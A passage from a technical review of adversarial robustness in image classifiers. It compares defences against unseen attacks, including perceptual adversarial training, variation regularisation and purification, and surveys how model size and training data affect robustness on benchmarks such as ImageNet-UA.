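Attacks less closely related to the training attacks are a harder test. In the original version of the study by Kaufmann and colleagues, Kang and colleagues trained a network on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks jointly, using the worst-case method and twice the compute of ℓ2 training. This raised the best mean UAR on six unseen attacks by only 0.2 points. Against ℓ∞ attacks, which it had trained on, the joint network scored 81.5, compared with 80.4 for ℓ2 training alone and 89.1 for the best network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. Adding ℓ∞ attacks barely changed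 the network, so this experiment is a weak test of whether variety helps.

Their other pairs show that joint training can make a network less robust to both attacks. A network trained only on ℓ1 attacks, at a budget of 306,000, scored 87 against ℓ1 and 59 against ℓ∞. Adding ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 to its training lowered these scores to 62 and 44.

Laidlaw and colleagues used a more varied list on CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping and recolouring attacks.

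| Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warping | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in each attack | 49.0% | 47.8% | 53.9% | 65.0% | n/a |
| All four, random | 22.0% | 23.4% | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.7% |
| All four, average | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% |
| All four, worst case | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |

The worst-case network has by far the best union accuracy, but it is 14 to 23 points behind the specialists on every attack except recolouring. This gap is much larger than the 5–10 points Tramèr and Boneh found, perhaps because pixel changes and warping have less in common than two norms do. Training on a randomly chosen attack each time fails almost completely on this list, although it worked fairly well for three norms. On ImageNet-100, choosing randomly among five attacks gave a union accuracy of 0.9%, while training on ℓ2 alone gave 12.3% against the same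 five.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the networks on two unseen attacks that limit how different the altered image looks from the original, as estimated by a neural network. Against the stronger attack, the average and worst-case networks both scored 1.1% accuracy, compared with 0.3% for the network trained only on ℓ2 attacks. Against the weaker one, the average network scored 10.6%, the worst-case network 8.6% and the ℓ2-trained network 6.3%. Training on four attacks took about four times as much computation but gave almost no protection against the stronger attack and only a little against the weaker one.

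Croce and Hein's results are more encouraging. They trained WideResNet-28-10s on CIFAR-10 and tested them on eight attacks outside the three norms. The ℓ0 attack changes a few pixels by any amount, the patch attack alters a small area of the picture, and the frame attack alters its border.

| Unseen attack | No adversarial training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | E-AT (ℓ1 and ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 0.1% | 7.3% | 13.2% | 40.9% | 39.5% |
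| Patches | 8.1% | 21.6% | 25.0% | 41.3% | 37.7% |
| Frames | 2.6% | 26.2% | 17.7% | 21.1% | 30.5% |
| Fog | 47.3% | 36.0% | 44.9% | 35.6% | 34.8% |
| Snow | 3.9% | 35.9% | 22.1% | 20.6% | 33.4% |
| Gabor noise | 35.0% | 52.5% | 43.5% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Elastic warping | 0.2% | 59.4% | 56.6% | 53.3% | 58.6% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 5.1% | 14.0% | 25.5% | 38.7% |
| Mean | 12.2% | 30.5% | 29.6% | 34.9% | 40.4% |
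| Union of all eight | 0.0% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 8.6% | 15.9% |

E-AT beats the best single-norm network by 5.5 points on average and nearly doubles its union accuracy, so adding a second training attack helped here against attacks that neither network had seen. Most of the gain comes from combining strengths that the single-norm networks already had. ℓ1 training protects better against ℓ0 and patch attacks, ℓ∞ training protects better against snow and Gabor noise, and E-AT comes close to the better of the two each time. Choosing the best single-norm network for each attack would give a mean of 40.8%, almost the same as E-AT's 40.4%. E-AT clearly beats all three single-norm networks only on frames and JPEG, and against fog it does worse than a network with no adversarial training.

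This may also explain why Kang and colleagues gained so little. ℓ2 training already gave much of the protection that ℓ∞ training would have added, whereas ℓ1 and ℓ∞ training protect against different attacks. If so, the number of training attacks matters less than whether each new one adds protection the others lack. The results of the three-norm methods in Croce and Hein's test are consistent with this. They averaged between 38.0% and 39.7% on the unseen attacks, slightly below E-AT, which trains on two norms.

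## Image defences designed for attacks they have not seen

A list of training attacks cannot include attacks that nobody has invented yet. Some defences instead start from an assumption about what future attacks will have in common, and train the model for that.

| Defence | What it assumes about future attacks |
|---|---|
| Perceptual adversarial training | The altered image looks almost the same to people, and a neural network can measure this |
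| Variation regularisation | A model whose features move little under the training attack will also have features that move little under a new one |
| Confidence-calibrated training | The altered image lands where the model has learned to be unsure |
| Purification | Noise and gaps destroy the attack, and a generative model can rebuild the picture without it |

### Perceptual adversarial training

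Ideally, a developer would train on every change too small for people to notice. No formula defines that set, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximated it with LPIPS, a distance that comes from a neural network. To compare two images, one feeds both through an image classifier, records the outputs of its internal layers and rescales them into one long list of numbers, φ. The distance between the images is the Euclidean distance between their lists. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses this distance as the attacker's budget:

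$$\min_{w}\;\operatorname{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{d(x',x)\le\epsilon}L(w,x',y)\Big],\qquad d(x',x)=\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert_2$$

In one version, φ comes from AlexNet, an older classifier whose weights stay fixed. In the other, called PAT-self, φ comes from the network being trained, so the distance changes as the network learns.

Moving an image back inside this budget is slow because the budget depends on a whole network. The training attack therefore lets the image exceed the budget, but subtracts from the attacker's score a penalty that grows over ten steps. This attack needs about twice as many forward passes as PGD when the network being trained is also used to measure distance. Training with PAT-self took about 12 hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10 and five days on four cards for ImageNet-100.

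Laidlaw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the distance and how often people noticed a change. They calculated this from averages for seven kinds of attack at three budgets each, so it doesn't show that the distance is accurate for an individual image.

The table shows their results for ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10. Neither PAT network trained on any of the four attacks.

| Training | Clean images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warping | Recolouring | Union |
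|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| All four, worst case | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| PAT-self | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| PAT with AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

PAT matches or beats a model trained on all four attacks, and takes about a quarter of the time to train. Most of its advantage over ℓ2 training comes from the warping attack, and it does worse than ℓ2 training against both pixel attacks. The AlexNet version also loses 13 points of clean accuracy. On ImageNet-100, PAT-self reached 32.5% accuracy against the union of five attacks, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training, and lost less than three points of clean accuracy.

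The test attacks were new to these networks, but many of them changed images by close to the amount allowed in training. The four attacks moved images by an average distance of 1.13, as measured with AlexNet, and the AlexNet version had trained with a budget of 1. Dai and colleagues later retrained it with a budget of 0.5, which raised clean accuracy to 86.6% but cut accuracy against warping from 64.5% to 5.8% and union accuracy from 27.8% to 2.1%. PAT therefore seems to resist warping because its perturbation set is large enough to include most of the warps, and a developer has to choose that size without knowing what the attacker will do.

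PAT also fails when a stronger attack searches the kind of perturbation set it was trained on. Laidlaw and colleagues built a stronger version of the training attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), and ran it with an AlexNet budget of 0.5. The best PAT network's accuracy under LPA was 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. People noticed LPA's changes in 27% of image pairs, compared with 12% for ℓ2 attacks. Relative transfer from LPA to the other four attacks would be almost 5 on CIFAR-10, mainly because the network gained so little robustness to LPA.

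### Is the perceptual distance necessary?

Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021) argued in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* that LPIPS is biased. A classifier's internal layers respond mainly to the object in the picture, so changes to the background add little to the LPIPS distance. An attacker limited by LPIPS will therefore tend to alter the background, and the network will train on too many background changes.

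They kept the idea of a penalty but replaced LPIPS with ordinary ℓ2 length, so that the training attack looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(w,x+\delta,y)-\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

The attack uses a penalty of λ per unit of length instead of a hard limit on the size of the change. It stops when a longer change would add more to the penalty than it gains. The change is large for images that the network classifies confidently and almost zero for images that it already gets badly wrong.

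At the attacker's optimum, making the change to the image one unit longer would raise the loss by exactly λ. If an unseen attack makes slightly longer changes than the training attack, its loss should therefore be higher by at most about λ times the extra length. This argument works only for small differences in length. It is of little use for warping, since equally visible attacks can have very different ℓ2 lengths.

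Azizmalayeri and Rohban tuned the methods they compared to have similar clean accuracy, so that none could gain robustness by giving up more of it. Against unseen attacks, their own method was on average 5.9 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 points more accurate on ImageNet-100 than the leading methods they tested, which included PAT. If these results hold up, much of PAT's benefit comes from letting the size of the change vary between images, and a distance based on human perception matters less than it first seemed to.

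### Variation regularisation

Dai and colleagues kept the usual perturbation set and changed what the network learns from it. Their bound on the gap between seen and unseen attacks shrinks when a model's features vary less, so they added that variation to the training loss:

$$\min_{f=g\circ h}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}L(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\Big]$$

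The first term is ordinary adversarial training. To estimate the second, the method starts two copies of an image at random points in the perturbation set and uses PGD to push their features (the network's final scores for each class) as far apart as possible. Unlike the first term, the second ignores the correct answer, so the network has to respond consistently to any two permitted versions of the image.

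Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255 or ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, then tested them on CIFAR-10. In the table, an image counts as correct only if the model also classifies it correctly under the training attack. The union covers the training attack, ℓ∞ attacks of size 12/255, ℓ2 attacks of size 1, warping and recolouring.

| Training | Clean images | Training attack | ℓ∞ at 12/255 | ℓ2 at 1 | Warping | Union |
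|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 24.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| ℓ∞, λ = 0.5 | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 24.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| ℓ2 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 34.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| ℓ2, λ = 1 | 85.2% | 67.4% | 13.4% | 40.7% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

The penalty barely changes accuracy under the training attack but helps a lot against warping, where relative transfer from ℓ∞ training rises from about 0.09 to 0.38. It lowers clean accuracy by only three points with ℓ2 training but by ten with ℓ∞ training, where it also gives no benefit against the larger ℓ2 attack. The gains are small on CIFAR-100, where union accuracy after ℓ∞ training rises from 2.4% to 3.5% and clean accuracy falls by six points.

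The main objection to the method is that it relies on an unproven link between variation under the training attack and variation under the unseen one. The link appears weak when the network trains on warps, where a penalty with λ = 1 raised accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255 only from 3.6% to 5.8%. Estimates of the link from trained networks are also unreliable. For one network, the formula gave an upper bound of 1.16 on the loss under a larger ℓ2 attack, but the measured loss was 1.51.

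Searching for the two most different versions of each image can triple the computation needed for training. Dai and colleagues reduced the computation for ℓ2 attacks by using one PGD step for each search. This method reached 10.1% union accuracy, compared with 0.3% for ordinary ten-step training. One step did not work well for ℓ∞ attacks, where single-step training is prone to the collapse described earlier.

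The penalty can also be added to PAT. With an AlexNet budget of 0.5, it raised PAT's union accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9% and its accuracy under LPA from 2.2% to 29.7%. Clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, to 85.1%, but accuracy against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks fell by about seven points. This is a much better trade-off than doubling PAT's budget, which gave 27.8% union accuracy but only 71.6% on clean images.

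A result this large under a gradient attack could be a sign of gradient masking. Dai and colleagues ran all four parts of AutoAttack on two networks trained on pixel attacks with the penalty. The random search, which uses no gradients, found nothing that the other attacks had missed. This suggests that gradient masking doesn't explain the results for those two networks, but it doesn't settle the question for the PAT networks.

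### Rejecting inputs instead of classifying them

A model can also decline to answer. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) describes a method that trains a network to give low-confidence answers on images altered by ℓ∞ attacks, then rejects any input on which the network's confidence falls below a threshold. The low confidence is meant to carry over to images further from the training data, including those altered by kinds of attack not used in training.

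The unseen attacks included larger ℓ∞ changes, ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 attacks, altered borders and random corruptions. They also included distal adversarial examples, which start from something other than a real image, such as noise. The method improved robustness to all of these and had higher clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training.

An attacker who knows about the threshold will try to make the network give wrong answers with high confidence. An attack designed only to cause wrong answers would make the defence look better than it is, so the evaluation used attacks that maximise confidence directly. It ran seven attacks, with up to 50 random restarts and 5,000 iterations, and counted the worst result for each image.

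Scores from this method are hard to compare with other robust accuracies because they depend on how rejected images are counted. Suppose a network faces 100 attacked images, classifies 30 correctly, rejects 50 and misclassifies 20. Its robust accuracy is 30% if rejections count as failures, 60% (30 out of 50) if rejected images are excluded, and 80% if only misclassifications count as failures.

The number that matters depends on the use. A rejection may be harmless if a person can check the image. But a camera that must recognise a stop sign immediately gains little from rejecting the image, and an attacker who only wants to disrupt a service may be satisfied with rejections. PAT and variation regularisation must classify every image, so comparing their scores directly with those of a method that can reject would favour that method.

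### Purification

Purification leaves the classifier alone and tries to remove the attack from the image first. In Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP), the method of Lin and colleagues, the version with the best results handles each image in three steps:

1. It adds random noise to the image and blanks out small patches at random, covering about a quarter of it.
2. A generative model, the purifier, rebuilds a complete picture from what is left.
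3. An ordinary classifier labels the rebuilt picture.

A purifier trained only to produce realistic pictures might rebuild a damaged cat as a convincing dog. AToP therefore fine-tunes it on attacked images x′, while the classifier f stays fixed:

$$L_{\text{AToP}}=L_{\text{gen}}(x')+\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,f(g(t(x')))\big)$$

Here t is the random damage, g is the purifier, and CE is the cross-entropy loss of the classifier's answer. The first term keeps the pictures realistic and close to the input, and the second penalises rebuilt pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Lin and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and made the attacked images with FGSM, the single-step attack, so AutoAttack and warping were both unseen.

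AToP was compared on CIFAR-10 with DiffPure, an earlier method that purifies images with a diffusion model, a slower type of image generator. The attack budgets were 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ2, and all the classifiers were ResNet-50s.

| Defence | Clean images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| PAT-self | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
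| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |
| AToP | 89.1% | 71.2% | 73.4% | 56.4% |

Both purifiers do far better than the trained classifiers on pixel attacks and have higher clean accuracy. AToP's lead over DiffPure is too small to mean much. Lin and colleagues tested on 512 images, so the lead amounts to about 6, 13 and 7 images in the three attack columns. AToP has a clearer advantage in speed. Generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning on them took 62 seconds with AToP's purifier and 144 minutes with a diffusion model.

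Fine-tuning also helped against attacks other than the one it used. With a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.6% to 72.9% for ℓ∞ changes and from 63.7% to 80.5% for ℓ2 changes of length 0.5.

These scores depend on how well the attacks handle the purifier. To find the best change to an image, an attacker has to work out how each pixel affects the answer through the random damage, the purifier and the classifier. The random steps and the deep computation can both cause gradient masking.

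Lin and colleagues used two standard remedies, averaging the gradient over many random draws and using BPDA, which calculates gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. BPDA seems to have missed many harmful inputs. In tests that used it, AToP with a ResNet-18 scored 84.4% against 1,000 steps of ℓ∞ PGD, but under AutoAttack with the same budget, AToP scored only 71.2% and 72.9% with two larger classifiers.

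A version that blanked out patches but added no noise scored 92.0% against FGSM and 36.7% against 20 steps of PGD. This gap resembles the single-step training failures described earlier. Accuracy rose to 39.5% when PGD ran for 1,000 steps. A longer attack shouldn't do worse, so PGD was probably following a poor or noisy gradient.

The version with noise did better in a separate test that averaged gradients over random draws. It scored 69.9% against ten steps of ℓ2 PGD and 68.8% against twenty, compared with 67.2% and 63.1% without fine-tuning. The developers ran these tests themselves, and twenty is few steps for testing a defence this complicated, so the figures for AToP are best read as upper limits on its robustness.

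### Updating a model as new attacks appear

In continual robust training, the developer doesn't try to predict future attacks, but fine-tunes the model each time a new one appears and tries to preserve its robustness to the old ones. Croce and Hein's fine-tuning experiments, described in the previous section, suggest that a few epochs can be enough to make a model robust to a new attack, but that the training must still include the old attacks.

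A new attack will still succeed until the developer notices it and updates the model. Until then, the model has only the robustness it gained from earlier training. Variation regularisation could therefore complement continual training. If warping were the new attack, the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 would start at 18.6% with the regularisation and 4.4% without it.

### Results at more than one model size

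Laidlaw and colleagues used only ResNet-50s, so their results can't show whether PAT works better in larger networks. Azizmalayeri and Rohban used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on ImageNet-100, so any difference between their results could come from network size or the dataset.

Lin and colleagues tested AToP with two sizes of classifier. Moving from WideResNet-28-10 to the much larger WideResNet-70-16 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 72.9% to 76.4% under ℓ∞ attacks and from 80.5% to 81.4% under ℓ2 attacks. The second gain amounts to only four or five images. Neither test included warping, and the researchers enlarged the classifier but not the purifier, which provides most of the defence.

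Dai and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, because they trained both ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10 on ℓ∞ attacks with several strengths of the variation penalty. WideResNet-28-10 has roughly three times as many parameters as ResNet-18.

| Penalty λ | Clean images, ResNet-18 | Clean images, WideResNet | Union, ResNet-18 | Union, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.8% | 85.9% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
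| 0.1 | 81.9% | 84.8% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| 0.3 | 79.4% | 83.5% | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 | 72.9% | 80.4% | 12.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.7 | not tested | 72.7% | not tested | 14.7% |

At the same penalty λ, the larger network is not consistently more robust to the union of attacks, and it does not consistently keep a larger share of its robustness to the training attack. The larger network keeps a share of 0.19 and the smaller 0.17 at λ = 0.3, but the larger keeps 0.24 and the smaller 0.26 at λ = 0.5.

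Size helps more with clean accuracy under the penalty than with union accuracy. At λ = 0.5, the larger network has similar union accuracy to the ResNet-18 but scores 7.5 points higher on clean images. A developer could use that margin to apply a stronger penalty. At λ = 0.7, the larger network has about the same clean accuracy as the ResNet-18 at λ = 0.5, and its union accuracy is two points higher.

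The difference in clean accuracy is probably real, since three training runs of the ResNet-18 at λ = 0.5 had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The two-point lead on the union, which counts images classified correctly under both warping and the training attack, is less certain. Dai and colleagues also tested both networks against warping alone, and both scored more than two points lower than on the union. Accuracy against warping alone should be at least as high as on the union if the warping attack is equally strong in both tests, so differences of about two points may come from the tests themselves.

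## Surveys of public image models of different sizes

The experiments so far compare only a few network sizes, because adversarial training takes a lot of computation. Attacking networks that other people have already trained takes much less, so a survey can cover dozens of models of very different sizes. But those models also differ in training data, architecture and training method.

### The ImageNet-UA benchmark

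For the 2023 version of their study, Kaufmann and colleagues built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA from nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. Each attack is a function A that turns an image x and a list of adjustable settings δ into an altered image:

$$x'=A(x,\delta),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon$$

The budget limits the settings, not the change in pixel values. The attacker uses PGD to find the settings that do the most damage. In the snow attack, for example, the settings are the brightness of each snowflake.

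The main score uses eight of the nineteen attacks. Elastic warping, JPEG, snow and Gabor noise resemble the attacks in the 2019 version, and the other four are new:

- Wood lays a pattern of concentric rings over the picture.
- Glitch greys the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each bar.
- Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons and adjusts their fill and borders.
- Pixel replaces blocks of the picture with their average colour, as in a low-resolution image.

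The score, UA2, is the model's average accuracy under the eight attacks, each at a medium budget, so a UA2 of 10 means 10% average accuracy. Unlike UA2, the 2019 score, UAR, divides by the accuracy of specialist models.

To check that the attacked pictures were still recognisable, Kaufmann and colleagues had people label them in a multiple-choice test and took the majority vote of four raters. People were right on 95.4% of clean pictures and 91.2% of attacked ones. The hardest attack was Glitch, at 80.2%, and people called another 16.0% of its pictures corrupted or ambiguous. For comparison, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates from a small human study that the original label no longer fits about 10% of CIFAR-10 images attacked with AutoAttack.

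### Scores with and without adversarial training

The table shows some of the benchmark's results on ImageNet, with two of the eight attacks listed separately.

| Model and training attack | Clean images | ℓ∞ at 4/255 | UA2 | JPEG | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0 | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9 | 39.7% | 0.3% |
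| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3 | 39.0% | 2.5% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8 | 52.6% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, none | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2 | 0.0% | 16.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, none | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7 | 14.3% | 46.2% |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as a stronger baseline than ℓ∞ training, but for these two ResNet-50s the advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Without that attack, the ℓ∞-trained network averages 10.4% accuracy and the ℓ2-trained one 10.2%.

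DINOv2 has the top score. It is a large vision transformer trained on unlabeled images, with no adversarial training. Its lead over the adversarially trained ViT-base depends on a single attack, Kaleidoscope. Without that attack, ViT-base averages 28.3% and DINOv2 averages 25.1%.

The paper gives two different sets of scores for DINOv2. A summary table lists 27.7% for the ℓ∞ attack and a UA2 of 27.2, while the full table lists 15.3% and 27.7. The full table is probably right, because its eight attack scores average 27.7 and an appendix repeats the 15.3%. The tables also disagree on whether ConvNeXt-base was trained with a perturbation budget of 8/255 or 4/255. The smaller budget seems more likely, because ViT-base was trained at 4/255 and has almost the same clean and ℓ∞ accuracy, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

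Even 15.3% overstates DINOv2's robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. Under PGD, its accuracy fell only from 16.7% to 14.4% when the budget quadrupled from 2/255 to 8/255, which suggests that PGD was failing to find inputs that fool the model. The two self-tuning versions of PGD from AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.0% at every budget tested. At 4/255, the same attacks lowered the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%. DINOv2's UA2 may also be too high, because the eight benchmark attacks rely on ordinary PGD. Kaufmann and colleagues did not repeat them with a stronger search.

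The benchmark also independently tests two defences from the previous section. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 had a UA2 of 25.0. Perceptual adversarial training reached 26.2, and adding variation regularisation raised this to 29.5. Perceptual training's lead over ℓ2 training was much larger in its developers' own tests, partly because they measured union accuracy, which a weakness to just one attack, such as warping, can sharply lower.

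Ordinary data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, helped more on CIFAR-10. Kaufmann and colleagues raised the UA2 of a WideResNet-28-10 from 37.3 to 45.1 by adding the augmentation method PixMix to ℓ∞ training at 4/255. PixMix without adversarial training gave a UA2 of only 15.0, though on a smaller network.

### Larger models without adversarial training

The clearest comparison of sizes in the benchmark uses ConvNeXt, a family of image classifiers. The second version, V2, adds a new type of normalisation layer and self-supervised pretraining, in which a network first learns from unlabelled pictures. None of the networks in this table had adversarial training.

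| Parameters | UA2, ConvNeXt-V1 | UA2, ConvNeXt-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| About 28 million | 5.1 | 9.8 |
| 89 million | 9.7 | 14.9 |
| 198 million | 10.6 | 19.1 |

Larger networks do better in both versions, but the smallest V2 network matches a V1 network three times its size. Increasing size alone also brings diminishing returns, as Kaufmann and colleagues report. ConvNeXt-V2-huge, the largest in the family, scored 17.7, slightly below the 198-million-parameter network.

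More training data can help too. In the 2019 version of the study, Kang and colleagues tested ResNeXt-101 with and without pretraining on about a billion images, roughly a thousand times the usual amount. Pretraining raised its mean UAR on the six unseen attacks from 13.4 to 19.0. About 60% of that gain came from fog and snow, perhaps because the pretraining images included many photographs of real fog and snow. UAR rose only from 1.8 to 1.9 against JPEG and from 2.5 to 3.0 against ℓ∞.

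Model size made little difference in the same test. SqueezeNet, a network designed to be tiny, had a mean UAR of 12.8, compared with 13.2 for a standard ResNet-50. Changing the training images helped somewhat more. A ResNet-50 scored 14.6 after training on images redrawn in other artistic styles and 16.2 after training on images with random noise added to small patches.

### A survey of 36 models

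The largest of these surveys by range of training data is by Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 image models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on anywhere from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The tests fall into six categories:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- semi-transparent circles laid over the picture, at four strengths
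- semi-transparent polygons in seven configurations
- objects cut out and pasted onto a black or noisy background
- ImageNet-C, a set of corruptions such as blur, noise and bad weather
- ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sketches, embroidery and other renditions of the objects.

For each category, Zimmerli and colleagues calculated the attack success rate, or ASR, as the share of originally correct answers that became wrong. (For the last two categories they had to estimate it from the drop in accuracy, which tends to give a figure about three percentage points too low.) They then averaged the six categories and fitted two separate curves:

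$$\text{ASR}=55.53-3.16\log_{10}(\text{images})\qquad\text{ASR}=141.18-13.39\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

The second formula gives an ASR of about 34% for a model with 100 million parameters and about 21% for one with a billion. But larger models usually train on more data, and the correlation between model size and data size was 0.59 in this sample. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both variables together, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered ASR by 12.5 percentage points, while a tenfold increase in training images lowered it by only 0.5.

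The fit has no margins of error, and many of the 36 models come from the same few families, so they are not independent evidence. Comparing models of different sizes from one family, trained on the same data, is a more direct test. The table makes this comparison using averages calculated from the survey's results for each category. The predicted fall comes from the combined fit.

| Family | Parameters | ASR, smaller model | ASR, larger model | Fall | Predicted fall |
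|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 23 million → 1,140 million | 32.6% | 10.3% | 22.3 | 21.3 |
| BEiT | 86 million → 307 million | 28.6% | 21.0% | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| ViT (32-pixel patches) | 88 million → 307 million | 40.8% | 39.7% | 1.1 | 6.8 |

Size helped about as much as predicted in two families but hardly at all in the third. The largest model in the survey, PaliGemma, fits the trend even worse. It has 2.9 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion images, yet its ASR was 32.0%, while the size formula predicts 14.4%. PaliGemma was not designed to classify ImageNet pictures, so Zimmerli and colleagues trained a single linear layer on top of it, and this workaround may have put it at a disadvantage.

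Models of the same size can also have very different ASRs. Four versions of CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with captions, each had 428 million parameters, but their ASRs ranged from 18.5% to 27.1%. The best was trained on 2.0 billion images, and its ASR was almost six points lower than that of a version trained on 2.5 billion. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that data quality, architecture and training objective matter more than scale. Their combined fit does not quite support this, since it includes none of those three factors and shows a large effect of size.

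### Random alterations and optimised attacks

None of the six categories involves a search for the change that does most harm to a particular model. The colour shifts are random, for example, and the circles and polygons follow fixed patterns. Results on such tests can be very different from results under an optimised attack, as Kaufmann and colleagues found when they ran their eight attacks with and without optimisation:

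| ResNet-50 training | Clean images | Random settings | Optimised settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 54.5% | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| ℓ2 | 56.1% | 43.2% | 13.9% |

With random settings, the standard network did best. All three networks kept about three quarters of their clean accuracy, so adversarial training gave little or no extra protection. It helped only when the attacker optimised the settings. A trend measured on random alterations may therefore not hold against attackers who optimise, and Zimmerli and colleagues call for gradient-based tests to see whether their trend does.

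Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned three ResNet-50s on pictures, half of which were covered with polygon masks. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, although the masks were not optimised against the network. They fine-tuned the first network only on masks of triangles in one colour scheme, at an opacity of 64 out of 255. They then tested it on ten familiar ImageNet classes under a denser mask of hexagons at twice the opacity. It classified 87.2% of the pictures correctly, compared with 26.2% for the original ResNet-50 and 86.5% for a DINOv2 model more than three times its size. Six people averaged 93.3% on a small sample of similarly masked pictures.

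Protection carried over well to masks with different shapes, densities and rotations, but poorly to new colours. All three networks did worse on a colour scheme that none had trained on. The network trained on randomly chosen masks in two colour schemes did best, and beat the others by 18% on masks where every setting was new. This experiment shows that training on one pattern can protect against related ones, but it used only one size of network.

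### General robustness and carryover

Most of these results measure general robustness, not how much protection carries over from adversarial training. DINOv2 was not adversarially trained, so its UA2 of 27.7 is not evidence of such carryover. Calculating relative transfer requires comparing the same network with and without adversarial training, and the ImageNet-UA results include this comparison for two networks of different sizes.

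| | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-base |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 26 million | 89 million |
| UA2 without adversarial training | 1.6 | 9.7 |
| UA2 with ℓ∞ training | 10.0 | 22.3 |
| Gain in UA2 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| Gain on the ℓ∞ attack | 38.9 | 58.0 |
| Relative transfer | 0.22 | 0.22 |

ConvNeXt-base is more than twice as robust to the unseen attacks, but the same share of robustness carried over, as in the made-up example at the start. Its higher score comes from a better starting point and a larger gain on the training attack.

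Two pairs are too few to be strong evidence, and the match is less exact than the identical ratios suggest. Kaufmann and colleagues do not list the ℓ∞ accuracy of ConvNeXt-base without adversarial training, so the table uses an assumed 0.0%, as it does for the other ConvNeXts without it. The two networks also have different architectures and may have had different amounts of training. A fairer test would adversarially train several sizes of one architecture on the same data and report relative transfer, not just higher scores on unseen attacks, such as the ℓ2 and ℓ1 gains that *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports for enlarged ℓ∞-trained models.

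## Enlarging adversarially trained image models

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) come close to such a test in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. They trained several sizes of the same architectures on ImageNet, always against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255. They then ran AutoAttack with budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1, so the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks were unseen. Because they also varied the architecture and the training recipe, their results show how much size matters compared with those choices.

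### The convolutional stem

Networks of about the same size can differ greatly in their robustness to unseen norms. Singh and colleagues list a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer (ViT-S) that an earlier team trained for the same number of epochs. The ResNet scores 35.5% and the transformer 36.6% under ℓ∞ attacks, but the gap is much wider under ℓ2 attacks (18.2% and 41.4%) and ℓ1 attacks (3.9% and 21.8%).

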